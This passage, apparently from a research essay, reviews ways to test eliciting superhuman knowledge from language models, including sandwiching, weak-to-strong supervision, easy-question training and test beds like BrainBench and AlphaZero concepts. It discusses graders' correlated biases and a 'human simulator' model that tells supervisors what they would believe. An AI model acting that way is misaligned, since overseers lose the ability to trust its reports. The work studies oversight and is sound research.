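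Evidence from other models gives reason to worry about a grader's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself and to reject right answers to questions it gets wrong. As a result, judges overestimated less accurate models, especially ones from the same company, and underestimated models more accurate than themselves. Underestimating more accurate models is particularly serious when testing for superhuman knowledge, because the judge would mark down some of the best answers.

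*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between the scores judges gave models and those models' similarity to the judges. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in the values reward models favour to their base models. These differences persisted when the researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data.

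It is hard to tell which of the two Sonnet assistants such biases would favour. Both came from the same base model, so a general bias towards Claude-like responses would raise both scores. But ICM's labels come entirely from concepts that Sonnet learned in pretraining, and if Opus learned similar ones, its reward model may score the unsupervised assistant higher. If the Opus reward model was trained on the same kind of human labels as the human-supervised Sonnet reward model, it may instead score the human-supervised assistant higher.

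Some of the other evidence favours human labels. On RewardBench's labelled pairs, the Sonnet reward model trained with ICM averaged 79% and scored lower than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. The unsupervised assistant also did worse on maths and code, where correctness is easiest to check, and better on chat and safety, where the score depends more on the grader's judgement. The researchers could have learned more by checking the maths answers, running the code and asking people to compare the chat responses without knowing which assistant wrote them.

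### What a fair test must report

- **Raw scores:** the baseline, method and ceiling scores behind any PGR, with the variation between runs.
- **Baseline:** the best result from simple alternatives, including a carefully checked zero-shot prompt and examples with random labels.
- **Ceiling:** how many reference answers it used, how the model learned from them, and whether more would raise the score.
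- **Choices that used answers:** the sign, layer, settings, class balance, consistency groups and stopping point, along with the score when none of these depends on the reference answers.
- **Failures:** every completed run, including those that collapsed, scored at the end and not at its peak.
- **Exposure:** what researchers know about the test questions in the pretraining text, and results on newly written questions where possible.
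- **Grader:** where the reference answers or scores came from, and how often the grader is wrong about each model on questions with independent answers.

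## Test beds where a weaker supervisor stands in for people

Nobody can yet score a model on knowledge that no person has, but researchers can test it on questions they have answers to, using a supervisor who knows less than the model. This supervisor stands in for humanity and may be a group of people without the relevant training, a small language model, or someone who can label only the easy questions. The researchers hide the reference answers from the supervisor and use them only for scoring. If a method gets good answers out of strong models with many different weak supervisors, there is some reason to hope that it will also work when the supervisor is the best that humanity can offer.

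### Sandwiching

OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on far more medical text than most people who give health advice on internet forums have read, but it tended to write like one of them. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) asked how people who understand less about illness than such a model could get its best advice and tell whether they had succeeded.

Cotra proposed practising on tasks at which some people are still better than the model. In this design, called sandwiching, researchers choose one group of people less capable than the model and another more capable, then look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the other's judgements. For example, they might fine-tune a coding model with demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers, then treat its performance as the ceiling and try to match it using a process that people who can't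 code can carry out. In a translation version, the experts are fluent in both languages, while the non-experts know one and have only a dictionary for the other.

The experts must stay out of the non-experts' part of the experiment. In the comments on the LessWrong version of the post, Cotra agreed with a reader's demand that no data from the experts enter the training. Cotra also agreed that non-experts may end up with results that only look good to them, a failure the experts' final grading should expose. Another reader suggested that an easy way to create non-experts is to give capable people too little time or withhold some of the facts.

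Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Scalable oversight means supervising systems that may outperform people at the task. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. The stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

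Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone, on average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| The model alone, with the best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model, on average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
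| Experts or untimed readers, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The votes give more weight to confident answers. On both tasks, a person with the assistant did better than either alone. With 100 questions per condition, chance could explain a difference of a few points, but probably not the 18 and 28 points that individuals gained. On MMLU, though, the model was barely better than the people meant to supervise it, since four unaided people who pooled their answers matched its score.

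The table leaves out one participant from each group. One scored 84% on MMLU without help and the other 89% on QuALITY, so neither could serve as a non-expert. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing them made it harder to observe cases where the assistant doesn't help.

Participants learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its long chains of reasoning. Some checked for contradictions by asking about each answer option separately and resetting the conversation in between. The assistant still misled them at times. When the vote reached the highest possible confidence, 19% of the MMLU answers and 12% of the QuALITY answers were wrong.

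Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. People supervising a superhuman model would have no such feedback. The feedback may not have mattered much here, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. The participants' own reasoning is a bigger problem for measuring elicitation, because the scores measure what a person and a model can do together, which may be more or less than what the model knows.

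Sandwiching requires experts who are better than the model. When no such experts exist, Cotra suggests giving experts and lay people the same AI assistance and checking whether both groups train equally good models. For a task such as picking stocks, researchers could also compare these models with one trained on a year of hindsight. Cotra sees no particular reason why techniques that have worked across many subjects and levels of skill should fail just as models overtake the best people. One possible reason is that the model could be a human simulator, which gives whatever answer its assisted supervisors would believe. The two groups would then agree, and their agreement would not reveal an error they share.

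### A small model as the supervisor

Experiments with people are slow. In December 2023, a team at OpenAI replaced the people with a small model, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Its strongest model was GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, but later studies still follow its design:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on part of the data with reference answers.
2. Have the weak supervisor label the rest of the data.
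3. Fine-tune a larger model, the strong student, on these labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on reference answers, to get the ceiling.
5. Score all three models on new questions.

All were base models from the GPT-4 family. OpenAI gave their sizes only as fractions of the computation used to train GPT-4, ranging from about a ten-millionth to the full amount. The researchers compared the smallest supervisors to GPT-2, a model from 2019.

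They tried three kinds of task. PGR here measures how far the student rises from the supervisor's accuracy towards the ceiling.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | With larger students | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, including science questions and moral judgements | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises | A confidence loss, which reached nearly 0.8 |
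| Finding the best next move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Falls | A chain of models of increasing size, each of which labels data for the next |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Stays low | Extra training on the text of the conversations, which reached 0.3 to 0.4 when training also stopped at the best point |

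Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, which is encouraging because their training rewarded them for agreeing with the supervisors' labels, even when those labels were wrong. But PGR was lowest on the preference task, which is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants. The researchers concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models. The chess results also suggest that students may recover less when the gap between supervisor and student is larger. The researchers planned to align models only moderately more capable than people, then use those models to work on the rest of the problem.

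The confidence loss rewards the student for trusting its own answers, even when the supervisor disagrees:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here w(x) is the probability the supervisor gives to "true", f(x) is the student's probability, and f̂(x) is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits a target. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training.

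Training on both terms is equivalent to training on a weighted average of w(x) and f̂(x). Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.9, which rounds to 1. In ordinary fine-tuning, the target is 0.4. With α = 0.75, it is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student's prediction barely has to change.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. When the two models were close in size, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The method also uses information about the overall share of true answers, because the researchers set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as true.

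By the end of training, the confidence loss puts three-quarters of its weight on the student's own answers. This makes it fairly close to an unsupervised method, and the supervisor's main contribution may be to show the student what the task is.

### Easy questions as the supervision

People label some questions more reliably than others, so a developer could train a model only on questions that people can answer with confidence. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works on school science questions, high-school and college questions in maths and science, trivia that requires combining several facts, and grade-school maths problems.

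They measured difficulty in seven ways. Six reflect what makes a question hard for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how hard it is for smaller models to learn to answer the question. These measures agreed only weakly with one another, but models were less accurate on harder questions under all seven.

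In their main experiments, Hase and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 a prompt containing eight or ten easy questions with answers, then tested it on hard questions. This closed 70 to 100% of the gap between the model's zero-shot accuracy and its accuracy with hard examples in the prompt. On the two science datasets, easy and hard examples worked equally well. Fine-tuning gave similar results, except on the maths problems, where easy examples were less effective.

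Very easy examples were less useful. On college questions, examples from eighth-grade science tests closed 74% of the gap, and examples from third-grade tests closed 57%.

Training on easy questions can work better than training on hard ones when the hard questions have more labeling mistakes. In one experiment, where hard questions were mislabeled twice as often as easy ones, the model trained on easy questions did better on the hard test once the error rates reached 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones.

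Ten school science questions can hardly teach a model college physics, so these gains seem to come from eliciting knowledge it already had. Some of the improvement might come from showing the model the format, as the later experiments with random labels suggest. Hase and colleagues checked this by prompting with trivial questions in the same format. Accuracy still depended on how hard the examples were, so format can't be the whole explanation. They could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

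Chess gave a less encouraging result. The website Lichess rates each puzzle by how players of different strengths do on it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes models fine-tuned only on easy puzzles, with a maximum rating set between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher they did about as well as before training or slightly worse. Perhaps they had learned to look for the kind of move that solves an easy puzzle.

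Anthropic suggests that easy-to-hard generalization may be especially useful when human labels on hard questions are systematically wrong, since training on those labels rewards a model for copying the errors. Leaving out the hard labels removes that incentive, but the model could still become a human simulator, which would fit correct labels on easy questions just as well as an honest reporter would.

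The hard questions in these experiments also had to be ones people can answer. A college physics question is hard for a child but not for a physicist. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, for which almost no amount of human effort produces a reliable label.

### How well a small model represents humanity

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* discusses two differences between its experiments and the real problem, either of which could make the results too optimistic. The first is how easily a student can imitate its supervisor's errors. A model trained on human text learns what people think and say, including their mistakes, but it has much less reason to learn the mistakes of one particular small model. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even though they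 had more capacity to learn them. Human errors may be much easier for a future model to copy.

The researchers tested how much this matters by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, so that the student could easily copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, because a real model would have to infer what people think instead of reading it in the prompt. But it shows that much of the original success depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to predict.

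In another experiment, the researchers created sets of labels that were all as accurate as the weak supervisor's but had different patterns of error, and the results varied greatly between sets. The errors were random in one set, while in others they fell on the longest questions, the shortest ones, or the ones the ceiling model was least confident about.

Friedl and colleagues' distinction between predictable and unpredictable mistakes explains why. If a supervisor gets the longest questions wrong, its student can learn to do the same. But the student can't predict random errors on new questions, so when the supervisor's errors are random, the student does best by learning the correct answers.

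PGR in this design therefore depends on the supervisor's errors as well as on the method. If human errors are easier to predict than a small model's, a method that scores 0.8 with a small model supervising could do much worse with human supervisors.

The second difference is that pretraining text contains human answers to today's tasks. GPT-4's pretraining text very likely included questions similar to those in the science dataset, so weak supervision only had to bring out something the model had seen people do well. The text would contain no such examples of superhuman knowledge, which may make that knowledge harder to elicit. Sandwiching has the same problem, because even when researchers keep experts out of the experiment, experts wrote much of the text from which the model learned about medicine or law.

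To avoid this kind of leakage, the OpenAI researchers also ran an experiment with images. The students were DINO models, which had learned from images without category labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. On the larger DINO model, a probe trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and one trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so PGR was 0.42. PGR was 0.58 for a smaller DINO model.

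Weak supervision can therefore bring out knowledge that never appeared as an explicit answer in pretraining. But people devised these picture categories and can recognise them, so the knowledge was not superhuman.

The researchers suspect that leakage inflates results for prompting more than for fine-tuning. Prompts may work especially well when a model has seen many similar texts. If that is right, ordinary benchmarks may overstate how well ICM and bootstrapped few-shot prompting work in particular, since both get their labels by prompting a base model.

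Small models and people also make different kinds of errors as supervisors. Small models make mistakes mainly because they lack capacity, while people share misconceptions and can believe a wrong answer because it sounds plausible, as some of the participants with the chat assistant did. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests checking the analogy by having third-graders supervise the strongest available models. Anthropic calls for test beds in which the supervision contains systematic errors that the student can exploit. Harris and colleagues' suggestible evaluator, who rewarded agreement with wrong sums, is a small example.

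*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and on how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The main limits come from the quality of the weak model and from the training objective, and a student that trains too long fits the supervisor's mistakes. For tasks with numerical answers, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Disagreement can be measured without reference answers, so this result could be useful for superhuman tasks if there were good reason to accept the assumptions.

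None of this makes the supervisor more like a person. AI agents in Anthropic's automated research raised PGR to 0.97, which shows that a method can do very well within this design but not how it would cope with human errors.

### Testing methods that use no supervisor

An unsupervised method can run on any of these test beds. The researcher gives it the questions without the supervisor's labels and scores its output against the same hidden answers. The method should do better than both the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels, because otherwise developers might as well collect human labels.

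The strong model's zero-shot accuracy is another necessary comparison. Hase and colleagues used it as their baseline because a strong model with no supervision can greatly outperform a weak supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is 60% accurate, the strong model is 75% accurate zero-shot and 78% accurate after training on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is 90%. The PGR is then 0.6 measured from the supervisor's accuracy, but only 0.2 measured from the strong model's zero-shot accuracy. In the 2023 chess experiments, some large students did worse after training on a much weaker supervisor's labels than they had zero-shot.

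Weak-to-strong datasets are the easiest to reuse for testing unsupervised methods, because they need no human participants. But without the supervisor's labels, they are ordinary benchmarks. They do little to test whether a method has found human beliefs instead of the truth, because a small model's mistakes are probably much less salient to the strong model than human beliefs are.

Sandwiching can test this if researchers record the non-experts' answers and check whether the method makes the same mistakes. Wen and colleagues ran a simple sandwiching test of an unsupervised method when they compared it with five annotators on author gender, but they compared only overall accuracy. At least the MMLU questions used in 2022 would no longer be suitable, because current models alone do better on them than the participants did with help. Limits on time or information could still put capable people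 at a disadvantage on harder questions.

Training on easy questions is probably the hardest baseline to beat. People can always label some easy questions, so an unsupervised method is useful only if it outperforms training on those or adds something to it. Where easy examples already close 70 to 100% of the gap, there is little left to gain. There may be more to gain on questions much harder than any that people can label, and on misleading datasets such as those of Canavan and colleagues, where easy labels did not make elicitation reliable either.

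Labels for easy questions can also replace some of the hidden uses of reference answers. A researcher can use them to choose a probe's sign, layer and stopping point without looking at the answers to the hard questions. The method is then no longer strictly unsupervised, but people could apply it in the same way to questions beyond their knowledge. This assumes that the choices that work best on easy questions also work on hard ones. Researchers can check this on a test bed by comparing those choices with the ones they would make using the withheld answers.

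## Tasks where models beat people and the answer is on record

On some tasks, models already do better than people, and a record, an experiment or a proof shows which answers are right. These tasks resemble the real problem more closely than weak-to-strong experiments do, because they compare models with actual people and their answer keys don't depend on anyone's judgement. But outscoring people only shows that a model has the knowledge. A test of elicitation also needs a gap between baseline and ceiling, and an attempt to close it with an unsupervised method.

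### Author gender from blog posts

The clearest attempt at such a test is the author-gender task. Wen and colleagues took pairs of posts from the Blog Authorship Corpus, an academic dataset from 2006, and asked which post in each pair a man had written. Through the freelancing site Upwork, they hired five annotators who were native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience. The annotators got 53.8% right on 48 pairs meant for training and 60% right on 100 test pairs. A Llama model reached 79.7% using labels from ICM, a method that searches for labels that predict one another. It reached 80.5% with reference answers and 77.0% with labels from GPT-4o.

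The human figure comes from a small sample. If each of the 100 pairs counts once, its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%. The true error may be smaller, because all five annotators answered every pair. The 53.8% on the training pairs can't be a majority vote, since 25 correct pairs out of 48 would be 52.1% and 26 would be 54.2%. It does match 129 correct answers out of 240 individual ones. If the 60% is also an average over individual answers, there were 500 of them, and the standard error would be 2.2 points if the annotators' errors were independent. They probably found many of the same pairs difficult, so the right figure is somewhere between 2.2 and 4.9.

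Even with the larger error, the model's 20-point lead is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the average accuracy of these five people understates what they could have done together. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 68% of the time.

The evidence that models beat people has held up better than the evidence that unsupervised methods can draw out what the models know. When Shrivastava and colleagues remeasured the baseline and ceiling in 2026, most of the gap between them disappeared.

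| Llama 3.1 70B on author gender | Original measurement | 2026 measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | About 65% | About 75% |
| Prompt with many reference answers | About 80% | About 78% |
| Gap left for a method to close | 15 points | 3 points |

The researchers do not know why the figures differ, though the prompt format may be part of the reason. On the new figures, the model beats the annotators by about 15 points when simply asked, so nearly all of its measured advantage over people appears without any special method.

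A gap of three points is also hard to measure. A one-point error in a method's accuracy changes its PGR by 0.33, compared with 0.07 when the gap was 15 points. If a researcher scored the baseline and the ceiling on separate sets of questions, each set would need about 1,600 for a three-point difference to equal two standard errors. Scoring both on the same questions would take fewer, but 100 would still be far too few.

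Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the model did significantly worse on this task with randomly labelled examples than with no examples, though such examples had helped on the other benchmarks. One round of bootstrapping, in which the model's own answers become examples in its next prompt, was enough to match the performance of prompts containing reference answers.

The test has two other weaknesses. Researchers have used the corpus for many years, so a model may have read some of the posts together with information about their authors. And nobody has shown whether the model's mistakes follow the same gender stereotypes as the annotators' mistakes. Because each pair has five answers, a researcher could check this by picking out the pairs that most annotators got wrong and scoring the model on those alone. A model that imitates human readers should do badly on them, however well it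 does overall.

### Results of neuroscience experiments

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) compared models with experts more thoroughly in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They built a test called BrainBench from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, a neuroscientist wrote an altered version that changed the main result but kept the background and methods. The altered version might swap the roles of two brain regions or turn a decrease into an increase. The task is to pick the original.

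The 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4% accuracy. Answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on the item were 66.2% accurate. The language models averaged 81.4%, and every one beat the human average.

The researchers did not ask the models which abstract was real. They calculated each version's perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

PPL = exp[−(1/t) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)]

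Here xᵢ is the i-th token and t is the number of tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

This scoring rule uses no reference answers, so it is a very simple unsupervised method. It worked better on base models than on versions trained for conversation, which suggests that training a model as an assistant can make some of its scientific knowledge harder to reach. The comparison with experts shows that perplexity brings out knowledge the experts lacked. To measure how much knowledge it misses, researchers would need to train the same model on labelled pairs of abstracts and use its score as a ceiling.

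A model could do well on BrainBench if it had memorised the original abstracts. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues looked for text that was hard to compress but unusually easy for the model to predict, a common sign of memorisation, and found none. However, this check has little power, because on models whose training text is known, it hardly distinguished articles in their training text from other articles. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding preprints and the test items. It too beat the experts, which is better evidence against memorisation.

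Models might also use a shortcut, picking out the edited abstract because it reads slightly oddly. Accuracy fell sharply when the models saw only the sentences containing the altered result, so they were using the background and methods too. Still, a result can fit badly with the rest of an abstract for reasons that have little to do with neuroscience. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. A high BrainBench score is good evidence that a model can predict results, but weak evidence that it could explain them.

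Some evidence suggests that the models were not just imitating experts. If they were, they should have struggled with the same items. But the correlation between item difficulty for a model and for people averaged only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. Any test bed that records human answers item by item could include this comparison as an easy check for a human simulator.

Models do not beat experts at predicting the results of every kind of experiment. In a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions, GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, about the same as the 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*). The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was 0.07.

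### Results of AI research

Predicting which of two ideas will work better is harder than spotting an altered abstract, because neither description contains a result. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The correct answer is the idea that scored better on most of the benchmarks in the conference paper. Each of their 1,585 test pairs includes at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends.

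One study compared a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that could search older papers with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language models. Five people with relevant backgrounds judged each pair.

| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with search | 29 | 64.4% |

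The model beat the majority vote by seven pairs, or 15.5 points. Each score has a standard error of about seven points, so that difference is only about 1.5 times its own standard error if we treat the two scores as independent. The model beat the best researcher by only two pairs, although choosing that researcher after seeing the results inflates the human score. The evidence that the model surpasses experts is suggestive at best. On the full test set it scored 77%, with a standard error of about one point, but nobody measured human accuracy there.

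The full set matters more for elicitation because GPT-4.1 did much worse on it before fine-tuning than after. With the best of ten prompts and the same search tool, the model scored 51.9% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 6,000 labelled pairs raised its accuracy by 25 points. Wen, Si and colleagues describe this as eliciting a capability, but the labels may have taught the model much of what it needed.

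The same training raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%. This favours elicitation, because the labels alone do not seem to contain an easy rule that any capable model could learn. But a stronger model may also be better at learning a difficult rule, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

The scoring also makes the starting score hard to interpret. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted a prediction as wrong if the model chose a different idea when the order changed. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the idea listed first would score zero. Part of the gain from fine-tuning could therefore come from choosing the same idea in both orders more often.

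In a follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,619 labelled pairs of research ideas. Its accuracy rose from 20.13% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. Random guessing would score 50%, so the starting score must reflect something besides ignorance, such as inconsistent or unusable answers. These comparisons are between models, so they do not show an advantage over people.

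Research prediction is especially interesting because experts have biases that can lead them to the wrong answer. For example, complicated mathematics can make an idea look better than it is. On pairs where the more mathematical idea had lost, the mathematics often misled the researchers but not the fine-tuned model. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not fool the model either. Wen, Si and colleagues then had a language model suggest hundreds of other features that might sway the predictions. For the 289 they tested, the fine-tuned model's accuracy averaged 68.5% on pairs where the feature favored the wrong idea.

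Those results are for a model trained on correct labels. Without them, an unsupervised method might find what looks impressive to a reviewer before it finds what works. Neither study tested an unsupervised method, so both show what models can do after supervised training, but not whether an unsupervised method could bring out the same ability.

### The next word

Base models are much better than people at predicting text, the task they are trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read passages from the web one token at a time and guess what came next. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which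 takes about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

Some of the gap arises because models divide text into pieces, called tokens, that are unfamiliar to people. It shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. In a second game, 54 people estimated which of two tokens was more likely to come next. They again did worse than small models, probably in part because people are bad at giving precise probabilities. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models' lead may also reflect how much general knowledge they can store.

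A model that beats people at predicting text may also be better at inferring some facts about the text, such as the author's gender. Knowing who wrote a passage, when, and what the writer was trying to do helps in predicting it, and most of these facts are not stated in the text. A test bed could include questions about many such facts, provided that a record of them exists outside the text. Prediction itself does not test elicitation, because a base model already outputs its predictions.

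### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for chess ideas that no person had and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

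They started from AlphaZero's own choices. In each position, the program considers many sequences of moves and picks one. The researchers compared its activations along the chosen sequence with those along a rejected one, and looked for a list of weights v that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the chosen and rejected sequences. Among the solutions, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to set most weights to zero. Such a v represents something that AlphaZero's chosen plan increases. Finding it requires no human labels.

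Most candidate ideas were useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked the idea could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept an idea only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

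In one of the surviving ideas, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, so that Black would push a pawn to h6 to attack it, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, although it seems to achieve nothing. That weakness lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later, a trade human players learn early to avoid, and still stand better.

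Each of the four grandmasters solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their individual scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. They improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

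This tests whether knowledge can be drawn out of a model, but it doesn't measure how accurate a model's reports are. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the correct answers came from the model itself. AlphaZero is strong enough at chess for its moves to be a reasonable standard. On a question where the model might be wrong or dishonest, agreement with the model would not show that an answer was correct.

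The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. The lesson may have taught the grandmasters specific ideas, or it may only have led them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but think that players of this level look for unusual moves anyway. When they trained earlier versions of AlphaZero, they included a comparison with lessons made from random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. A second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would help to separate the two explanations.

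AlphaZero was not trained on anything people wrote, so it is unlikely to represent what people believe about chess. A search of its activations is therefore unlikely to find human opinion instead of the model's own knowledge. The same search in a language model could find human opinion, which is one of the main difficulties with language models.

### Questions settled after training ends

A model can't have memorised an answer that did not exist when its training data was collected. Everyone alive at the time also lacked the answer, so they form a natural comparison group. It is hard to make sure that the date really rules out the model having seen the answer.

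Publication dates are an imperfect guide, because researchers often circulate results before a journal prints them. Search tools can also bring in later information, so Wen, Si and colleagues restricted theirs to papers from before June 2024. They also tested their model on 33 pairs from a project whose ideas had never appeared on the internet, and it got 21 right (63.6%). This avoids leakage almost completely, but carrying out each idea took expert researchers an average of 103 hours. With only 33 pairs, the score is 1.6 standard errors above chance.

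Training a model only on old text avoids both the wait and the cost, because researchers already know what happened after the text was written. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes several other such models. TiMaGPT is a series of twelve small models with cutoff years between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Their developers wanted forecasting models whose training data could not include the events being forecast. Ranke-4B goes back further, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

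Asking a current model to pretend that it is 1913 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when a question depends on that knowledge only indirectly, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Even a model trained from scratch on old text can pick up modern facts. The developers of Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1930, did not use modern AI systems to transcribe scanned pages because these systems can insert present-day facts.

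Teaching a historical model to follow instructions can also leak modern knowledge into it if people today write the examples. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) restricted the answers in their examples to vocabulary from historical documents. They also built a set of 2,344 historical events to check that their model, TypewriterLM, contains information about the time before its cutoff but not after it.

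Models trained only on text from before a given date could support a demanding test of elicitation. For example, Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved, and most geologists rejected the idea for decades. Much of the evidence, such as matching fossils and coastlines on opposite sides of the Atlantic, was already in print. The training data for a model limited to text from before 1913 would therefore contain both this evidence and a strong human belief that the continents had not moved. A tester could see whether an unsupervised method recovers that belief or the conclusion the evidence supports.

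The main obstacle is that historical models are weak. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens, far less text than current models are trained on. If it got the continents wrong, the most likely reason would be that it had never reached the right conclusion, and no elicitation method can recover a conclusion the model hasn't reached.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language life and thought between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers compared the probabilities they gave to different answers, but commercial models were better at writing their own answers. The historical models' weaker written answers may partly reflect poor writing rather than missing knowledge, which would leave room for elicitation to help. However, the benchmark does not test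 whether a model can go beyond what people believed at the time.

### A proposed test: the exponent of matrix multiplication

A mathematical proof can settle a question that experts had been getting wrong. A recent proof of this kind suggests the test proposed below.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, describes how quickly the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. The school method takes about n³ operations. Decades of research had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that OpenAI's AI-generated proof shows it is exactly 9/4. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and the November proof showed that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

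A test could work as follows:

1. Choose models whose training data ends before October 2026, and give them no access to the internet.
2. Write opposing statements, such as "ω equals 2" and "ω is greater than 2", and mix them with statements about algorithms whose truth was already known.
3. Record what experts expected, using only surveys and papers from before October.
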